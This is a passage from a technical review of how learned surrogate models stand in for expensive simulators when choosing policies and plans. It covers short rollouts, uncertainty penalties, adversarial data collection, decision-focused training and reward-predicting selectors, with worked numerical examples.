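A candidate can be a complete policy, evaluated by a full simulator run. Ma and Zhao show that their guarantees for choosing from a fixed list then also hold for a finite list of policies, however many steps each run has. Since returns vary between runs, each policy may need to be run many times. At the two well sites, the eastern well always returns 8.13 points, while the western well averages 7.60 with a standard deviation of 3.97. The difference of 0.53 reaches two standard errors after about 225 runs of the western well.

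The guarantee requires that only simulator runs count as evidence. Suppose two policies are worth 0 and 10 points, but the surrogate predicts 10 and 0, and an analyst records these predictions as measured returns. Each new prediction agrees with the earlier ones, so the confidence intervals shrink until the worse policy looks certain to be better, even though the simulator was never run.

Old records cannot always replace simulator runs. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves that choosing between policies from logged data is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating their values. The proof shows how to estimate a policy's value using a method that only chooses between policies. The method is given the policy and an alternative with a known reward r, and its choice shows whether the policy is worth more or less than r. Seven such choices,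 each halving the range, narrow a value between 0 and 100 down to a range of less than 1 point. Some cases are easier, such as when all the policies are equally good and any choice is right.

Ma and Zhao leave open how to certify a single improvement step while a policy is still learning. An error in one step changes the states that all later decisions start from, so checking each step in isolation is not enough. An analyst can audit the finished policy, but that doesn't show which step went wrong.

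### Calibration under the policy in use

A surrogate can also be accurate for one policy and inaccurate for another, which matters when the available records come from an old policy. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, using data from two real changes in ordering policy at a large retailer. Their simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times and uses a model learned from historical data for the rest, so here it corresponds to the surrogate, and the real supply chain corresponds to the simulator.

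In the first deployment, a year-long randomised trial covered about 20,000 products. For every unit that the model predicted, the real system ordered about 0.70 units and received 0.67. The ratios for inventory and sales were closer to one, at about 0.90 and 1.00. These figures come from simulations that restarted from the real state every week. Without the restarts, the R² for goods received fell from 0.47 to 0.12, although the ratio of real to predicted goods hardly changed.

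The researchers then simulated the new policy for all products, including those that had stayed on the old one. Predictions matched reality better for the products that had used the new policy. The researchers take this as evidence that accuracy depends on the policy, but acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the difference between the policies. Even a perfect simulation of the new policy would differ from what happened under the old one. Simulating the old policy for the products that used it would be a cleaner test.

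Their forecasts are better evidence that a model trained on records from one policy can be inaccurate under another. They trained the same network to forecast total deliveries, either on simulated runs of the new policy or on real records from earlier policies. In the second deployment, which covered about 100,000 products, the one-week forecasts had an average error of 12.7 percent after training on simulated runs and 25.6 percent after training on real records. In the first deployment, the errors were 13.3 percent with simulated runs and 15.0 percent with real records, a difference well within the uncertainty.

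## Methods that limit the loss from surrogate error

Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties limit the loss from surrogate error by changing how the planner uses the surrogate. The other methods change the surrogate itself, through its training data or what it learns to predict. None of these methods makes it safe to skip running the chosen plan in the simulator.

### Short rollouts from simulator states

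Errors have less time to accumulate in a short rollout. If a surrogate misplaces 1 percent of the probability per step, up to 63 percent can be misplaced after 100 steps, but at most 5 percent after five. Because many tasks need far more than five steps, *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates the length of the rollout from the length of the task. Its method records the states that the policy reaches in the simulator, starts rollouts of k steps on the surrogate from many of these states, and trains the policy on the results. The training data still include late stages of the task, because some rollouts start there.

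The starting states come from earlier versions of the policy, which adds an error of its own. Let ε_π be the largest share of action probability by which the new policy differs from the old one in any state. Let ε_m be the share of probability that the surrogate misplaces per step where the new policy goes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rollouts overstate the new policy's return by at most

2 · [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m/(1−γ)]

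Each additional step in the surrogate lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1−γ), so it helps only while the discounted policy change, γᵏε_π, is larger than the surrogate's error per step, ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change of 2 percent, the best length is 69 steps if the surrogate's error is 1 percent per step and 11 steps if it is 1.8 percent. If the error is 2 percent or more, the best length under the formula is zero, which means not using the surrogate at all. The formula is useful only for comparing lengths, because its limit on the loss is too loose. For 69 steps the limit is 338 points, although the largest possible return is 100.

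Nobody knows ε_m for a new policy in advance. A cautious estimate adds 2ε_π to the error measured under the old policy. That sum is always larger than ε_π, so under the formula the surrogate should never be used. Janner and colleagues measured how the error actually grew as a policy moved away from its data. It grew more slowly when the surrogate had more training data, and they used this result to justify short rollouts.

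One study trained policies with a learned surrogate and scored them in a physics engine, which corresponds to the simulator here. For a simulated four-legged robot, training with the surrogate for 300,000 simulator steps gave the same return as training the same algorithm without it for 3 million. For a hopping robot, surrogate rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The surrogates tended to underestimate the policies' returns, so there was little sign that the policies exploited surrogate errors.

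The method needs the simulator throughout training. The 300,000 steps equal 300 full runs of 1,000 steps each. At 13 minutes per run, they would take 65 hours if run one after another.

Most leading methods still keep their rollouts short, but Ni and colleagues found that this can make plans worse if the learned estimate of all later rewards is wrong. At the western well, a policy can't learn about the leak from one-decade rollouts if the records contain no states from the third decade.

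### Penalties for uncertainty

Pessimistic planning changes the search by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward. The penalty is λu, where u is an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty and λ sets the penalty's weight. The planner therefore favours plans that combine high predicted reward with low estimated uncertainty. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* lists MOPO (2020) among the methods that penalise a policy for leaving a fixed dataset.

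The table applies the penalty with λ = 1 to plans A, B and C, using two different sets of uncertainties.

| Plan | True return | Predicted return | Uncertainty, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Uncertainty, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks C, with a regret of 8. In case 1, the penalty removes the false advantage of C, and the planner picks A. In case 2, the predictions for A and B are still exactly right, but the surrogate's uncertainty about A is higher, so the planner picks B, with a regret of 2.

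The penalty does give a guarantee if λu is at least as large as the value gap of every policy:

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λu(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − λu(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2λu(π*)

Regret is therefore at most 2λu(π*), which is 2 points in case 1 and 6 in case 2. The error for C can be any size without changing this limit, as long as C's penalty is at least as large. The limit depends on the surrogate's uncertainty about the *best* plan, so pessimism works well if the data cover good plans and poorly if the best plan is unusual.

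The result also depends on the penalty weight λ. In case 2, any value between about 0.17 and 0.8 leads to plan A, but the planner can't know this range without the true returns. No value of λ helps if the uncertainty estimates rank the plans in the wrong order. If the estimate for C in case 1 were 0.9 instead of 9, the planner would choose C for any λ. This is a realistic danger because the uncertainty estimates in the robot audit were too small by a factor that grew during the rollout.

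A penalty based on disagreement needs several networks but no further simulator runs, except to compare the plans that different values of λ produce. Measured gains can be small. The consensus rule for visual planners, which includes such a penalty, raised success in full runs by only half a point on average. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, object that conservative methods can make a policy give up risky actions even when their rewards are high. Pessimism also does not correct the surrogate's errors in the regions that the planner avoids.

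### Retraining where the surrogate can be exploited

Another response is to collect data in those places. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* describes this as a game. An adversary looks for the policy with the largest value gap, and the surrogate changes to make that gap as small as possible:

minimise over surrogates: the largest |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| over all policies π

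If the largest remaining gap is D, regret is at most 2D for any policy chosen by a thorough search. But nobody can test every policy, so the method gives the adversary an easier task. The adversary acts in the simulator, and its reward at each step is the surrogate's prediction error there, measured by the Wasserstein distance. If the value of a state changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

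largest value gap ≤ γL × highest return in the error task

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for an adversary, the policy with the highest return in a task that rewards surrogate error. A *critic*, a network that learns to tell the simulator's next states from the surrogate's, estimates that error. The surrogate then trains on the states that the adversary reached, and the cycle repeats.

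The paper calls this relation a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper limit. A policy can collect large prediction errors that don't affect returns. For example, if the surrogate leaves out the static on a background television, the adversary would earn a high reward by staying near the screen. The practical version reduces this problem by adding the task reward to the adversary's reward. This keeps the data close to the behavior of competent policies, but the search no longer covers the worst case over all policies.

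The main experiment scored plans in the simulator on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching a target with an arm. The adversarial method and a baseline each had 1 million simulator steps, and the baseline collected its data with an ordinary reward-seeking policy. A new policy was then trained on each finished surrogate alone. Averaged over five repeats, policies trained on the adversarial method's surrogates came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained on the baseline's surrogates failed in three.

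The implementation trains the final surrogate on the adversary's data with an ordinary likelihood loss, so the gain in these tasks probably comes from where the adversary collected the data rather than from a new training loss.

A second experiment compared prediction errors in five tasks whose initial data contained too few difficult situations, such as ground contact and joint limits. The method reduced the error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. However, the baseline received no new data, so almost any additional data might have helped. For the pendulum, the average error over all states rose by 38 percent, while the error in difficult situations fell by more than half. This surrogate could therefore be worse for a policy that stays in ordinary states.

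Weighting new data too heavily also made training less reliable. For a hopping robot, the error in difficult situations was 0.077 when new samples could count up to 3 times as much as others, 0.119 when the limit was 10 times, and 0.140 for the baseline.

One million simulator steps is a lot for a single policy, since Plotzki and Peitz trained one directly in their fluid simulator with 400,000. The method makes more sense if people will use the same surrogate to plan many different policies. It also requires a simulator that can run under any conditions the adversary selects, so a fixed set of records isn't enough.

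### Training on the interventions of interest

People who know in advance which policies they will consider can include them in the training data. Dyer and colleagues did this for their simulated epidemic by drawing the policy for each training run at random from a fixed set that included policies with and without lockdowns. They also trained a small network to convert the simulator's infection and recovery rates into rates for the surrogate. The conversion helps because people in the simulator infect only their neighbours, while the classical epidemic equations assume that everyone mixes.

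The table compares the mean squared errors of three designs on new simulator runs: a neural network alone, the classical equations alone, and a combination of the two.

| Design | Training data | Test set including lockdowns | Test set without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Without lockdowns | 4.94 | 0.29 |
| Network | With and without | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Equations | Without lockdowns | 2.24 | 0.44 |
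| Equations | With and without | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Both | Without lockdowns | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Both | With and without | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Leaving lockdowns out of the training data harmed the network alone the most. On the test set that included lockdowns, its error was 14 times as large as with full training data, while the error of the equations alone was less than three times as large. Built-in knowledge of how an epidemic spreads made up for some of the missing data.

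Training on lockdowns raised the error on runs without lockdowns by about 40 percent for the two designs with a network in the surrogate, and more than quadrupled it for the equations alone. Dyer and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as minor, which is fair only for the two designs with a network. The equations can adapt only through the translated rates, so fitting lockdowns better made them fit ordinary runs worse. A planner comparing policies without lockdowns would be better off with the surrogate trained without them.

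Each training set contained 1,000 simulator runs, so adding lockdowns required no extra runs. At 13 minutes per run, completing one set in sequence would take nine days. The gains are reductions in prediction error, measured against the simulator. Dyer and colleagues did not search for the best lockdown and run it, so the effect on regret is unknown. If a search tried something outside the training set, such as two short lockdowns, the surrogate's errors could again be large.

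### Training on errors that affect the decision

The right data still leave open which errors training should correct first. In *Sim2Act*, a second model called the calibrator gives each error a weight. For action a in state s, the weight is

exp(s·w_a) / Σ exp(s·w_b)

where the sum covers all actions b, so the weights in each state add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps. The calibrator adjusts its parameters w to make the weighted error as large as possible, and the surrogate then learns to reduce that error.

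Cao and colleagues want to correct errors that change the ranking of actions, but their formula gives larger errors more weight whether or not they affect the ranking. If a surrogate predicts values of 7.9, 8 and −20 for plans A, B and C, underestimating A by 2.1 makes the planner choose B instead of A. An error of 22 for C doesn't affect the choice, but the calibrator would give it more weight, so the method could use the surrogate's capacity to correct C rather than A.

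Sim2Act also changes how the policy is trained. It adds noise to each state, compares the predicted rewards within the resulting group of noisy states, and favours actions whose predicted reward is above the group's average. This is meant to make the policy robust without penalising every uncertainty.

Cao and colleagues tested both changes on three sets of supply-chain records with about 28,000 to 165,000 items. They calculated a score by adding average profit and the on-time rate, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Sim2Act raised the score of the earlier method it builds on from 1.103 to 1.123 on the largest dataset, from 1.272 to 1.291 on the second and from 0.649 to 0.672 on the smallest. The surrogate's overall accuracy on the largest dataset was practically unchanged at 93.5 percent. When the researchers added noise in tests on that dataset, the score fell to 1.122 with Sim2Act and to 1.034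 with the earlier method.

These scores may not measure real improvements. Order records show only the results of decisions that were made, not what other decisions would have led to. Cao and colleagues define robustness by the surrogate's predicted reward, and their main text describes no independent simulator for scoring the policies. If a surrogate produced the scores, part of the gain could come from exploiting the surrogate's errors. A convincing test would require simulator runs, although the method itself does not.

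*Decision-focused learning* uses regret as the training loss. At the two well sites, a surrogate that predicts the leak probability causes a regret of 0.53 points if its prediction is below about 0.335, and none otherwise. This loss is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change in the prediction usually doesn't change the loss or show which way to adjust the surrogate.

*Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) smooths the loss by averaging it over random changes to the prediction. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the smoothed regret falls from 0.40 points at a predicted probability of 0.30 to 0.28 at 0.33 and 0.05 at 0.40. This gives training a slope to follow towards the better decision.

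Regret is slow to compute because it requires solving the planning problem and finding the true cost of the solution for every training example in every round. With 1,000 examples and 100 rounds, this takes 100,000 calculations. Signorelli and Lombardi replace most of them with estimates from Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the algorithm does the full calculation and adds the result to the model's data.

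In benchmarks, the method reduced the number of full calculations and gave decisions about as good as those of other leading methods. The evaluation used the true cost function, which can itself be a simulator. Strong smoothing can still move the minimum of the loss to a worse decision, and a threshold that is too loose lets training follow a wrong estimate.

### Predicting the reward directly

A surrogate can also predict a plan's result without predicting any of the steps in between, as the oil well network of Valiyev and colleagues does. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* predicts only which of two candidates will score higher. The candidates are programs that AI agents write for machine-learning tasks. Executing a program corresponds to running a simulator and can take hours.

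The selector, ForeCritic, learned from 5,000 pairs of programs in which the better program was known. It then picked the better program in 79.4 percent of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 54.5 percent before this training. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it was right 71.5 percent of the time. General language models reached 53 to 62 percent on overlapping sets of pairs, even though some reasoned about how the programs would run.

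The paper proves that predicting the run before choosing a program can't beat the best possible direct choice, because the prediction uses only the task and the programs and so adds no information about the winner. It also shows that a selector that predicts first can reproduce any direct one. But the theorem compares ideal selectors, so which approach works better with a real network and limited data is still an empirical question.

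A surrogate trained to predict everything can lead to choosing the worse program. In one example, each run produces a log with one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, all either 0 or 1. The first program succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its irrelevant entries is 1 with probability 0.1. For the second program, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. If the surrogate must use a single probability for all the entries in a log, the best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for the first program and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for the second. Planning with this surrogate always selects the second program, at a regret of 0.5, whereas planning with a surrogate fitted only to the success entry selects the first.

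The researchers also used ForeCritic inside three agents and executed the final programs, so the scores come from real runs. The table gives averages over ten tasks. Jev is a general-purpose selector that is right on only 56 percent of pairs.

| Agent | Score: original, Jev, ForeCritic | Time in seconds: original, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600, 0.499, 0.599 | 3,164, 725 |
| ML-Master | 0.616, 0.484, 0.609 | 3,711, 497 |
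| ForeAgent | 0.527, 0.472, 0.607 | 4,111, 884 |

The time savings are large, but the scores are hard to interpret because each task was run only once and the averages combine seven tasks where higher scores are better with three where lower scores are better. The lower averages with Jev are consistent with a weak selector misdirecting the search, but they are not strong evidence for it.

Predicting winners can also lead to worse plans when outcomes are uncertain because, as the paper notes, the option that wins most often may not score best on average. The western well beats the eastern one in 60 percent of runs but has a lower expected return, so a selector trained on the winners of single runs would learn to choose the western well. A selector that predicts the expected reward would avoid this problem.

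Labelling 5,000 pairs takes up to 10,000 runs, or 90 days if they run in sequence at 13 minutes each. Fewer runs are needed if the same candidates appear in several pairs. The resulting selector also works for only one definition of success. If the company doubled its penalty for leaks, a surrogate that predicts leaked mass could rescore every plan immediately, while a selector that predicts only winners would need new labels and new training.
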